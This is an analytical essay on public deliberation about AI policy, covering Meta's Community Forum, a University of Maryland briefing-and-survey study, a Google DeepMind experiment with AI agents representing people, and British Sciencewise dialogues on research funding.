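Some of the individual effects are less certain than they appear. Chang and colleagues don't say that they assigned people to the control group at random, and the two groups dropped out at very different rates. In Germany, participants and the control group already differed significantly on 13 of the 36 proposals before the event. The largest German effect, 1.01 points, was on the proposal that chatbots should rely mainly on sources from the user's own country. Support rose by 0.48 among participants and fell by 0.53 in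 the control group, so the control group's decline accounts for more than half of the estimated effect.

Participants also became better informed, but many still lacked basic knowledge. The share of Germans who knew what it means for a chatbot to "hallucinate" (to present false information as fact) rose from 39.5% to 60.0%. Among Americans, it rose from 34.0% to 49.6% after a weekend on the subject. Only 24.4% of Americans correctly identified the kind of data used to train language models.

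The forum offers some evidence on whether the public's views would move closer to those of AI experts if people knew more. The share of participants who thought AI had a positive impact rose by 4 to 9 points in every country, reaching 54.4% in the United States. But Chang and colleagues published no control-group figures for that question. Many participants also tried a chatbot for the first time between the two surveys, which may have affected them as much as the discussions did.

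Another deliberative poll is more useful because it compared changes in support with a control group. Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology* summarises the poll, in which Sveinung Arnesen and others studied attitudes to the use of AI in government decisions on parole, refugee placement and welfare-to-work programmes. Participants became more supportive overall after learning about these uses. Knowledge may therefore make people more favourable to particular uses of AI, although the small shift among Americans in Meta's forum suggests it wouldn't close most of the gap with experts.

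### Meta's use of the results

Meta announced the forum in *Bringing People Together to Inform Decision-Making on Generative AI* (2023), saying it aimed to gather feedback on the principles people wanted new AI technologies to follow. After the event, Broxmeyer, a governance director at Meta, wrote in *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (2024) that the company's teams had been "reviewing these findings" because they could help with planning. Broxmeyer didn't name any product or rule that Meta had changed.

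Broxmeyer also wrote that participants' perspectives changed by as much as 20.5%. That figure matches the rise in the share of German participants who could define a hallucination, which is a gain in knowledge, and no national shift of opinion in the Stanford tables is that large. Broxmeyer also claimed that the discussions increased support for chatbots using past conversations, as long as people are informed. Support rose in Spain and the United States, but it fell slightly in Germany and hardly changed in Brazil. Only the rise in Spain was clearly larger than the change in the control group.

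Meta has continued to hold these events. Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* describes one with 887 people in India, Turkey, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and South Africa. It calls the findings a "helpful perspective" but again names no change to a product. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) has since reported on a forum about AI wearables, held in November 2025. Nothing in Meta's statements shows that the participants changed a decision.

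### The Maryland policy simulation

The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation briefs people before surveying them but does not hold a discussion. Between 30 July and 7 August 2025 it surveyed 1,202 American adults from several opt-in panels, with a response rate of 7.9%. *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) contains the questionnaire and results.

The survey took about 20 minutes. Respondents first read what AI programs can do and how they might help, for example by finding tumours earlier. They then read about harms, including biased decisions and fake videos, and about experts' disagreement over whether AI could escape human control. They also read that government can either act after a product has hurt somebody or try to prevent the harm. Respondents then considered six proposals for regulation, such as compulsory testing and a treaty banning weapons that choose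 by themselves whether to fire.

One proposal would require AI companies to tell the government, on request, what data they used to train their AI and how they obtained it. Respondents read four arguments, one at a time, and rated each as very convincing, somewhat convincing, somewhat unconvincing or very unconvincing.

| Argument, in the order shown | Side | Very convincing (%) | Very or somewhat convincing (%) |
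|---|---|---|---|
| Tests can't reveal every problem, so government needs to see the training data | For | 30 | 78 |
| Company secrets could leak, and companies can check their own data | Against | 21 | 59 |
| Without access, government may never discover that a company collected data illegally | For | 36 | 80 |
| Government shouldn't search a company's property without going to a judge | Against | 24 | 66 |

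They then read the proposal again and rated how acceptable it was from 0 to 10, with 5 labelled "just tolerable". Of the respondents, 65% rated it above 5, 18% rated it exactly 5 and 17% rated it below 5. Finally, they had to say whether they favoured or opposed it, and 74% favoured it.

Two thirds of respondents (66%) found the argument about searches convincing, yet three quarters (74%) supported the proposal. Since these figures add up to 140%, at least 40% of the sample must have done both. These answers are consistent because respondents were rating how good each argument was, and they could find an argument against the proposal convincing but the case for it stronger. For example, a person can accept that disclosure carries a risk of leaks and still think that illegal data collection is a bigger problem.

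The ratings may also have been generous, since there was no neutral option and most of the people who found the opposing arguments convincing chose only "somewhat". Each of the survey's 26 arguments was convincing to a majority. The difference between the two sides is therefore more informative than either percentage, as it was in the Wisconsin survey. On training data, an average of 79% found the supporting arguments convincing, compared with 62.5% for the opposing ones.

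Some of the 74% were not enthusiastic. If everyone who rated the proposal above 5 favoured it and everyone who rated it below 5 opposed it, then half of those who called it "just tolerable" ended up in favour, making up about one supporter in eight. Some of them would probably have answered "unsure" in an ordinary poll, but this survey didn't offer that option.

The program's announcement of the new results, *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), compares them with its March 2024 survey on the same policies. Support for disclosing training data rose from 72% to 74%, which could easily be chance, and support for compulsory testing fell from 81% to 79%. Support for the weapons treaty changed the most, falling from 81% to 74%. Opinion after a briefing thus seems fairly stable, although any slant in the briefing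 would have pushed the results in the same direction both times.

The survey can't show whether the briefing changed anyone's mind, because the program didn't ask about the proposals beforehand or give an unbriefed group the same questions. Adding such a group would be easy, since it would only need to answer the final question on each proposal.

### Cost, depth and bias

| | Meta Community Forum | Maryland policy simulation |
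|---|---|---|
| People | 1,545 participants and 1,108 in the control group, in four countries | 1,202 in the United States |
| Time | One weekend | About 20 minutes |
| Chance to discuss and ask questions | Yes | No |
| Opinions measured before the briefing | Yes | No |
| Organiser | Meta, with Stanford and the Behavioural Insights Team | University of Maryland |
| Who checked the material | Advisory committee | Experts from each side of the debate |

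The forum let people ask about whatever puzzled them, which a questionnaire doesn't allow. But the groups may have heard different arguments, depending on who was in each group, while everyone in the simulation read the same ones. People who can spare a weekend are also probably less typical than people who can spare 20 minutes.

Neither organiser's report gives a cost. Konya, Schirch and colleagues (2023) write in *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* that a citizens' assembly, in which a group of citizens usually meets for months, costs hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars. They tested a cheaper process in which Americans read about a subject, wrote short answers to questions and voted on one another's answers. An AI model turned the points of agreement into a draft policy, which experts and more members of the public then revised. Each run involved more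 than 1,500 people, took two weeks and cost about $10,000, or less than $7 a person. Konya works for Remesh, the company whose software they used. Exchanging written answers is also a much more limited form of discussion than a weekend of conversation.

Whoever writes the briefing or chooses the questions can influence the result. Meta, which sells products that use AI, chose the forum's four countries. The proposals covered how chatbots should behave, but not whether companies should build them or governments should restrict them. Even if the committee's checks made the material on each proposal fair, the agenda could still be incomplete. The growing opposition to using conversations without people's knowledge is more believable, though, because it was an inconvenient result for a company like Meta.

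The Maryland program had experts from both sides check that its briefing was accurate and that its arguments were the strongest available. This is a better safeguard than any in the one-sided polls on California's AI safety bill, and it resembles the method used in the poll that an opponent helped to write. The arguments were still somewhat unbalanced, since the first one in all five sets supported the proposal. The case for compulsory testing also included real examples, such as software that wrongly accused thousands of people of benefit fraud, while the case against it was mostly abstract. Neither the questionnaire nor the announcement names a funder, so readers can't judge whether the funder had a stake in the result.

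### Opinions that voters don't yet hold

A critic could say that informed opinion is of little use to politicians, because they answer to voters who haven't read the briefing. A campaign against a disclosure law wouldn't give each side two arguments, and it might resemble the California Chamber of Commerce's one-sided poll, in which 28% supported SB 1047. A legislator who relied on the 74% could be badly surprised.

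One reply is that these surveys aren't meant to predict an election. James Fishkin, who directs the Stanford lab, says the forum revealed the public's "considered judgments" about AI. Anyone who decides on the public's behalf has good reason to want those judgments, just as a patient's family would want to know what the patient would choose after hearing the doctor's explanation. Besides, an ordinary poll on a subject as unfamiliar as training data would largely measure reactions to its wording, as the rival polls on SB 1047 seem to have done. Voters may also learn more about a policy once it affects them.

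This reply works well for a research funder, who doesn't face an election and whose grants may run for years. It is less useful to a politician who needs votes soon. The suggestion that voters will eventually reach the same conclusions is also untested in these cases, because neither organiser followed the participants to see whether their opinions lasted, or checked whether other people came to share them. A politician would learn most from comparing the briefed participants with an unbriefed group, which the Maryland survey lacked, because the difference would show how much explaining there was to do.

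### AI agents that speak for people

Discussion is hard to expand because people have to attend it. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (November 2026), Anthis, Burke and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose sending AI agents instead. In their system, an agent interviews a person and then argues for that person's views in a written discussion with other agents. A separate AI drafts the group's policy. The researchers hope this will let people contribute to many more decisions, including technical ones that would take them a long time to understand.

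The researchers first tested the system on simulated people with backgrounds and opinions invented by an AI model. In 1,000 discussions about rules for groups of AI agents, the participants agreed so readily that every discussion ended at the earliest point allowed. The researchers then switched to a task with real conflict, in which participants had to divide a fixed budget among four priorities. On AI in biology, for instance, money could go to finding new treatments or to restricting uses that might help somebody make a bioweapon.

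To measure a person's influence, they compared the budget that person wanted with the one the group adopted. If *p*ᵢ is the percentage the person would give to priority *i*, and *g*ᵢ the percentage the group gave it, the similarity is

100 − ½(|*p*₁ − *g*₁| + |*p*₂ − *g*₂| + |*p*₃ − *g*₃| + |*p*₄ − *g*₄|).

Someone who wanted a split of 40, 30, 20 and 10 would have a similarity of 80 with a group that chose 25 for each. In 6,000 discussions among Google's own models, the average similarity between a simulated person's wishes and the budget chosen by their agent's group was 75.0. The average was 68.8 for groups in which that person had no agent. Being represented therefore added only about 6 points, though one agent among five was unlikely to dominate.

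In another 5,947 discussions, agents had more influence if they wrote longer messages, cooperated less, stated their preferences in numbers or spoke later in each round. Agents based on Anthropic's Claude had more influence than those based on the other four models. Telling an agent to argue more analytically made no detectable difference. These results are worrying for a method that is supposed to reward good reasons, because people could gain influence by choosing a better model or telling their agent to be stubborn.

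The researchers then recruited 746 Americans through Prolific. Everyone tried three processes in random order, each on a different topic. In one they joined a discussion with four AI agents, in another an agent represented them, and in the third a single AI interviewed them and decided alone. Average satisfaction was 7.6 out of 10 for taking part directly, 6.9 for being represented and 6.1 for the single AI.

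Anthis and colleagues report that representation closed 68% of the satisfaction gap between the single AI and direct discussion, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. The 68% comes from the most favourable of their three satisfaction measures, and the same calculation gives about 58% and 40% for the other two. No participant had a discussion with other humans, so the experiment doesn't show how the agents compare with a deliberative poll. When asked to imagine such a discussion, participants were evenly split over whether they would prefer it to being represented by an agent.

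There is less evidence on how closely the agents matched the people. Participants rated their own agents and generally agreed that the agents had represented them accurately and said nothing they wouldn't say, although one complained that their agent was "steamrolled". People may rate an agent highly if it sounds reasonable, even if it has missed something they care about. A stricter test would be to have each person and their agent divide the same budget separately, then measure how similar the results are.

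Even an agent that passed this test might not reach the conclusion the person would have reached by taking part. People who joined the discussion themselves changed their budgets by an average of 15.4 percentage points, so an agent that faithfully defended their interview answers would have been defending a budget they no longer wanted.

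## Public dialogues for research funders in Britain

British funders who want the public's views on research can get help from a programme called Sciencewise. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology funds it through UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the country's largest public funder of research. Sciencewise supports public dialogues, in which members of the public spend several hours or days discussing a scientific question with experts and policymakers. According to Involve's *How much does a public dialogue cost?*, Sciencewise has delivered more than 70 dialogues, on subjects from embryo research to climate adaptation.

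The recent dialogues closest in subject to AI research asked people what they wanted from research or from AI, but not how much public money either should get. Funding decisions that changed because of a public dialogue are also hard to find.

### How Sciencewise works

A dialogue starts with a government department, regulator or research council that has a decision to make. Sciencewise's *The Government's Approach to Public Dialogue on Science and Technology* (January 2018 edition) requires every dialogue to be connected to such a decision, and calls this connection a "policy hook". The commissioning body must also be potentially willing and able to change its mind. Sciencewise provides an adviser and pays up to half the cost (Weeks, 2026, in *Sciencewise*). Involve puts the full cost at £200,000 to £450,000, so the commissioning body must pay at least £100,000.

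Organisers usually recruit a few dozen people, with quotas for characteristics such as age, ethnicity and region. Groups this small can't measure how common an opinion is, because even a random sample of 33 people would have a margin of error of about 17 percentage points. Unlike deliberative polls, dialogues therefore concentrate on people's reasons, and Sciencewise asks organisers to explain disagreements as carefully as any shared conclusions.

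Experts explain the subject, answer questions and listen to the discussion. Interested organisations, such as businesses and pressure groups, help oversee the process and the material that participants receive. Sciencewise recommends starting with a broad question where possible, for example asking how the country should meet its energy needs instead of whether to build new nuclear power stations. People asked about nuclear power stations can reject them, but have no obvious opportunity to say what they would prefer.

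The organisers then report to the commissioner, which should tell participants how it used their views. Ministers and other officials still make the decision, and Sciencewise makes them responsible for explaining why they adopted or rejected the results. An independent evaluator examines the process and its effects. A dialogue's influence would be fairly easy to trace if commissioners always published their reasons.

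### The People's Vision for R&D

*People's Vision for R&D* (2024), by the social research organisation NatCen, is a set of principles for involving the public in research rather than, as its title suggests, a statement of what the public wants from research and development. The Campaign for Science and Engineering (CaSE), which campaigns for research to be a political priority, commissioned it. NatCen brought together 33 people for ten hours of online discussion over four sessions in May 2024.

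NatCen recruited participants from its probability panel and set quotas that included political leaning and familiarity with research. It invited extra people under 30 and from ethnic minorities, who are more likely to drop out, and reserved more places for people with no qualifications. It screened out active researchers because people with specialist knowledge would make the group less like the general public. An appendix lists the excluded jobs, which include chemists, archaeologists, mathematicians and data scientists. One active researcher still took part because their job wasn't on the list. NatCen also excluded postgraduate students but allowed administrators at research organisations to take part.

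The group also had more people with degrees than planned. NatCen's table of participants shows 20, against a quota of 12. The participant columns add up to 40, the number of people invited, so the exact mix among the 33 who came is unclear.

The workshop participants wanted public involvement in research to draw on people's own experience and benefit society, and wanted researchers to put enough time, money and energy into it. They also asked for openness about who funds a project and why. NatCen didn't ask them which research the government should pay for. The surveys before and after the workshops included the statement "R&D should not be funded by taxpayers", but NatCen's report doesn't give the answers.

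AI was only a small part of the discussions. It was the subject of one of the 11 projects that NatCen used as examples, and each small group looked at only six. In that project, the Greater Manchester People's Panel for AI, nine people spent two days learning about data, AI and ethics and then questioned businesses and researchers about their ideas.

The participants' principles in the People's Vision are weak evidence that people want a say in which grants a funder awards. Half of the involvement that NatCen described was of that kind, and the other half meant taking part in research, for example by collecting data. According to the facilitators, participants understood the distinction, but it didn't matter much to them, and they talked about involvement in general.

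NatCen had also planned to ask about trade-offs, such as whether to involve a small, targeted group or a large, representative one, but dropped the idea when it became clear that people needed more time and information. The question of how much research councils should spend on research that involves the public was left for a later dialogue. If ten hours weren't enough for these questions, a funder that wants the public's help dividing an AI budget will need a longer event or a much narrower question.

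CaSE had decided in advance that public involvement should increase. It told participants that they could disagree, but no speaker argued against involving the public. Speakers did mention drawbacks, including less money for other research. Participants spent ten hours with people who believe in research, so it is unsurprising that most were positive about it by the end.

A companion report, CaSE's *People's Vision for R&D* (2024), urged research organisations to commit long-term funding to public involvement and suggested that funders consider a joint call for a shared platform where organisations could exchange ideas and training. These recommendations were CaSE's own, based partly on the dialogue.

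The clearest formal reply came from the Health Research Authority, which reviews the ethics of health research. Its article *Our role in the CaSE public dialogue report* (2024) says the author was "thrilled" by the report. But the authority had helped to shape the project by joining the preparatory workshops, and one of its managers sat on the project's expert group, as did a programme manager from UKRI. Its praise is not evidence that any funder changed a funding call or a budget.

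CaSE's later survey of 8,000 British adults, *Public Attitudes to R&D 2025* (2026), reports that about half had not engaged with research recently but would like to. This suggests that the interest extends well beyond the 33 participants, although saying yes in a survey is much easier than attending four sessions.

### Cambridge and Liverpool

The University of Cambridge's AI programme, ai@cam, held two day-long workshops in September 2024 about using AI in public services. In these workshops, 21 people in Liverpool and 19 in Cambridge discussed four of the new Labour government's priorities (Harris, Kinsella and Mendez-Sayer, 2024, *AI and the Missions for Government*). A recruitment firm chose people with a range of knowledge and views about AI, and each participant received £180. Every small group included at least one AI specialist, whose job was to listen and to explain how AI is or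 could be used.

| Subject | What participants hoped for | What worried them |
|---|---|---|
| Health | Less paperwork, earlier diagnosis, faster drug development | AI deciding on treatment alone, chatbots replacing people in mental health care |
| Education | Help with marking, homework suited to each pupil | Loss of empathy in teaching, more time on screens |
| Crime and policing | Faster identification of crime hot spots, shorter court delays | Biased facial recognition, constant monitoring |
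| Energy and net zero | Better management of the electricity grid, smarter meters | AI using more electricity than it saves, upgrades that poorer households can't afford |

Participants wanted developers to work with the people who would use their systems, to reduce bias and make the systems more reliable. They also wanted independent regulators that included members of the public to monitor AI in each sector. They asked for laws to stop technology companies from gaining too much influence over public services.

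A research funder could use some of these findings. Support for faster drug development is a reason to fund AI in that field, and concern about electricity use is a reason to fund more efficient systems. But participants didn't have to choose between the two and weren't told what either would cost, so the table lists good ideas without ranking them by priority.

The choice of topics affected what people talked about. Harris and colleagues report that many participants first brought up job losses without prompting, but that this worry receded once the discussion turned to overworked nurses and teachers. People then talked about AI as a "co-pilot" that would help staff without replacing them. This shift resembles the framing effects in survey experiments, although participants here could have raised job losses again. A workshop about AI in general might well have produced a gloomier report.

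Harris and colleagues name one route to influence, ai@cam's own Policy Lab, which the findings would inform during autumn 2024. The lab uses research evidence to help develop AI policy. This may have helped the findings reach officials, but it doesn't commit anyone to funding different research.

DARE UK's *A pilot public dialogue* (2026) was about AI trained on sensitive data, but the conversation often drifted to ChatGPT and similar systems. Gallup's interviewers had already found that people mostly think of chatbots when they hear "AI", and facilitators evidently can't always prevent this either. DARE UK announced a larger dialogue on the same topic as its next step.

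### The People's Panel on AI

Connected by Data, a group that campaigns for communities to have more say over data, organised the People's Panel on AI in November 2023. The panel's members attended the AI Fringe, a series of events held around the British government's AI safety summit. They then presented seven recommendations, including that the panel should continue.

Connected by Data's *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5* (2023) reports that people from Google, Mozilla, the trade association TechUK and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of data and AI on society, responded at the presentation of the panel's recommendations. One listener called it the most important AI event of the week. These responses show that influential people were listening, but they don't show that any company or institute agreed to the recommendations.

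The panel continued in some form. Connected by Data's *People's Panel Bulletin* (2024) describes members speaking at a school's conference on AI in education and joining a workshop on educational technology. The panel then advised Public Voices in AI, a research project that ran in 2024 and 2025. UKAIRS's *How to build the AI-enabled society* says that panel members guided how the research developed, were most involved in an online comic about AI, and advised on materials to help researchers and companies involve the public.

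Of these cases, Public Voices in AI comes closest to linking a recommendation to research funding. Responsible AI UK (RAi UK), a UKRI programme, funded the project, which gave the panel more work, as the panel had requested. But there is no evidence that the request led to the grant. According to RAi UK, the founder of Connected by Data belonged to its working group on public participation, along with people from the Ada Lovelace Institute and Sciencewise. The researchers may have invited the panel because they already knew about it, in which case the recommendation may have made no difference.

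The Ada Lovelace Institute was also a partner in Public Voices in AI. The project surveyed more than 3,500 people across the country, worked with community researchers in Belfast, Brixton and Southampton, and reviewed over 300 earlier studies. It also surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers in different countries about involving the public in their work. The project's members found plenty of interest among the public and researchers, but complained that the government had left the public, and experts on involving it, out of its AI Opportunities Action Plan. Involving the public is their field, so they had a stake in making this complaint, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that the earlier panel had changed how the government makes AI policy.

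### Leaving out the expert's question session

Most dialogues let participants question an expert in person. Finding a suitable expert takes time, and experts sometimes cancel. The innovation foundation Nesta ran 36 workshops on AI in public services, with 280 people broadly reflective of the British population, to test whether the expert Q&A is necessary. It reports the results in *We dropped the expert Q&A from half our workshops. It barely mattered*.

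Nesta randomly assigned participants to workshops, half of which included a question session with an independent AI expert. The workshops were otherwise the same, and all included nine short animated videos that Nesta had made with experts and that were independently checked for accuracy and balance.

People in the same workshop influence one another, so their answers are not 280 separate pieces of evidence. If one group has a very funny member, for example, everyone in it may report a better time. Nesta allowed for this with a statistical model of the form

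*y*ᵢⱼ = *a* + *bx*ⱼ + *u*ⱼ + *e*ᵢⱼ,

where *y*ᵢⱼ is the score that person *i* gave in workshop *j*, and *x*ⱼ is 1 if that workshop had a question session and 0 if it didn't. The term *u*ⱼ stands for whatever the members of a workshop had in common, and *e*ᵢⱼ for the remaining differences between individuals. The effect of the session is *b*. Nesta checked whether a model with *b* fitted the data better than one without it.

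The session made no clear difference to any of the four outcomes that Nesta measured. Participants rated the quality of the discussion at 4.76 out of 5 and thought the process about equally effective with or without the session. Their attitudes to AI, including trust and comfort with its use in public services, became more favourable by an average of 0.39 points on a five-point scale either way. Enjoyment was 0.20 points higher with the session on a scale of about ten points, with a *p*-value of 0.27, so a gap at least this large would appear about 27% of the time if the session had no effect.

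These figures imply a 95% range for the effect on enjoyment of roughly −0.16 to 0.56 points, so the trial can rule out a large improvement but not a modest one. The trial is less informative about the quality of discussion, because an average of 4.76 leaves room for an improvement of only 0.24 points. Nesta acknowledges both problems.

Every participant heard from experts, because Nesta had researched what people were likely to ask and answered many of those questions in the videos. The trial compared videos alone with videos plus a live session, so it doesn't show that dialogues can do without experts. It also didn't measure whether people learned more or reasoned better after questioning an expert, which is the main reason for having the session.

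Nesta used one expert on one topic and suggests that the session might matter more where experts disagree. Experts do disagree about research spending. In the British dispute of 1973, Lighthill and his critics agreed on many facts about AI but drew opposite conclusions about its value. A video could present both positions, but a member of the public might ask a question that neither side had anticipated.

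The trial also can't show what caused the 0.39-point shift in attitudes, because everyone attended a workshop and, unlike Meta's forum, it had no control group.

Nesta mentions another experiment from the same project, in which well-run online workshops did about as well as in-person ones. Sciencewise's 2018 guidance says that some of the discussion must be face-to-face, which may add unnecessary expense if Nesta is right. RSA (2025) has called for more studies comparing automated and manual methods of running dialogues.

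### Following the money

The best-documented effects of Sciencewise dialogues are on regulations and guidance. Involve's *National government* says that the Department for Transport updated its drone safety regulations in line with a dialogue's findings, and that the Health Research Authority saw the value of a dialogue when it drafted guidance on linking patient data with human tissue. Involve has helped to run Sciencewise, so it has reason to pick the most flattering examples, but others can check whether the regulations changed.

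Effects on research funding are harder to find. LSE's *Sciencewise shows that participation can work* (2013) describes a dialogue on the funding and regulation of stem cell science that Sciencewise oversaw between 2007 and 2010. The Biotechnology and Biological Sciences Research Council, which awards public grants, commissioned it. But a review, *Future of Science Governance* (2011), concluded that the impact of Sciencewise's dialogues on the institutions that commissioned them "remains unclear".

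More recent plans relate more closely to spending decisions. In *Priorities for public insight in research and innovation policy*, which covers 2024, UKRI said it was supporting more dialogues led by its own staff and looking for ways to involve the public in choosing future research priorities. It was also planning work on AI with Responsible AI UK. UKRI didn't attach a budget to these plans.

In its first AI strategy, published in February 2026, UKRI committed £1.6 billion directly to AI over four years, its biggest single area of investment for 2026 to 2030. In their accounts of the dialogues on AI, none of the organisers claims that the dialogues influenced that sum. Even a £450,000 dialogue would cost less than 0.03% of it, so cost can't be the obstacle to asking the public about it.

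The lack of influence is easier to understand given who commissioned the three exercises. CaSE is a campaign group, ai@cam belongs to a university and Connected by Data is a small organisation outside government. None of them controls the national research budget, so none could promise participants that their conclusions would affect it. The exercises lacked what Sciencewise calls a policy hook for funding.

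In spring 2026, the University of Edinburgh gathered 99 participants for a day, and their report asked the British government for long-term funding for the national supercomputer. The university hosts that computer, according to Edinburgh Futures Institute's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI*. University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* describes the event as a "stakeholder assembly", a gathering of interested parties. The request is poor evidence that the public wants to pay for the supercomputer, because it benefits the organiser and the participants weren't chosen to represent the public.

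### Does dialogue just make decisions look legitimate?

Critics say a funder can settle the important questions first, hold a dialogue about the details, and then claim that the public has had its say. Participants in the People's Vision similarly worried that involvement could be tokenistic, and they wanted to hear how researchers had used their views.

Some organisers have given the critics reason for suspicion. Manchester Metropolitan University says its People's Panel for AI aimed to "build public trust in AI" and repair negative perceptions created by the media. An organiser with that aim assumes that the public's distrust is the problem, when the distrust might be justified. To its credit, the panel let people question AI developers directly, so they could also have become more sceptical.

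The example that Sciencewise holds up as a success can be read either way. In 2012 a dialogue commissioned by Britain's fertility regulator considered an IVF technique that uses genetic material from three people to prevent mothers from passing on mitochondrial disease. It gathered the views of more than 1,000 members of the public and almost 2,000 other interested parties. The technique became legal in 2015. Weeks says there was little controversy because the dialogue had made the technique more acceptable, by identifying people's ethical concerns so that regulations could address them.

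If the regulations changed to meet those concerns, the dialogue served its purpose. But Weeks presents greater acceptance as the achievement, and offers no comparison to show how much of that came from the dialogue. Scientists also reviewed the technique's safety and Parliament debated it before it became legal, and either could have reassured people.

Funders reply that their own rules forbid holding dialogues just for show. Sciencewise's guidance says that a dialogue should begin as early as possible and should not simply seek support for "preconceived policies". UKRI points to its dialogue on future flight, which covered technologies such as flying taxis before most people had heard of them. The staff who commissioned it said it would help them design something the public would want, "rather than later persuading them to accept technology".

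That is a good argument for early dialogue, since it is much cheaper to change a plan than a finished aircraft. UKRI also says that policymakers and funders who take part are "almost universally convinced" that public insight improves their work, but this is weaker evidence, because people who chose to commission a dialogue are unlikely to call it a waste of money.

The drone regulations suggest that dialogue can change policy, so the critics are wrong if they mean that it never changes anything. They have a stronger case on research funding, because the funders can point to rules and good intentions but not to a grant programme that grew, shrank or ended after a public discussion of it. A funder could answer them by publishing its draft budget before a dialogue and its final budget afterwards, with a reason for each recommendation it rejected.
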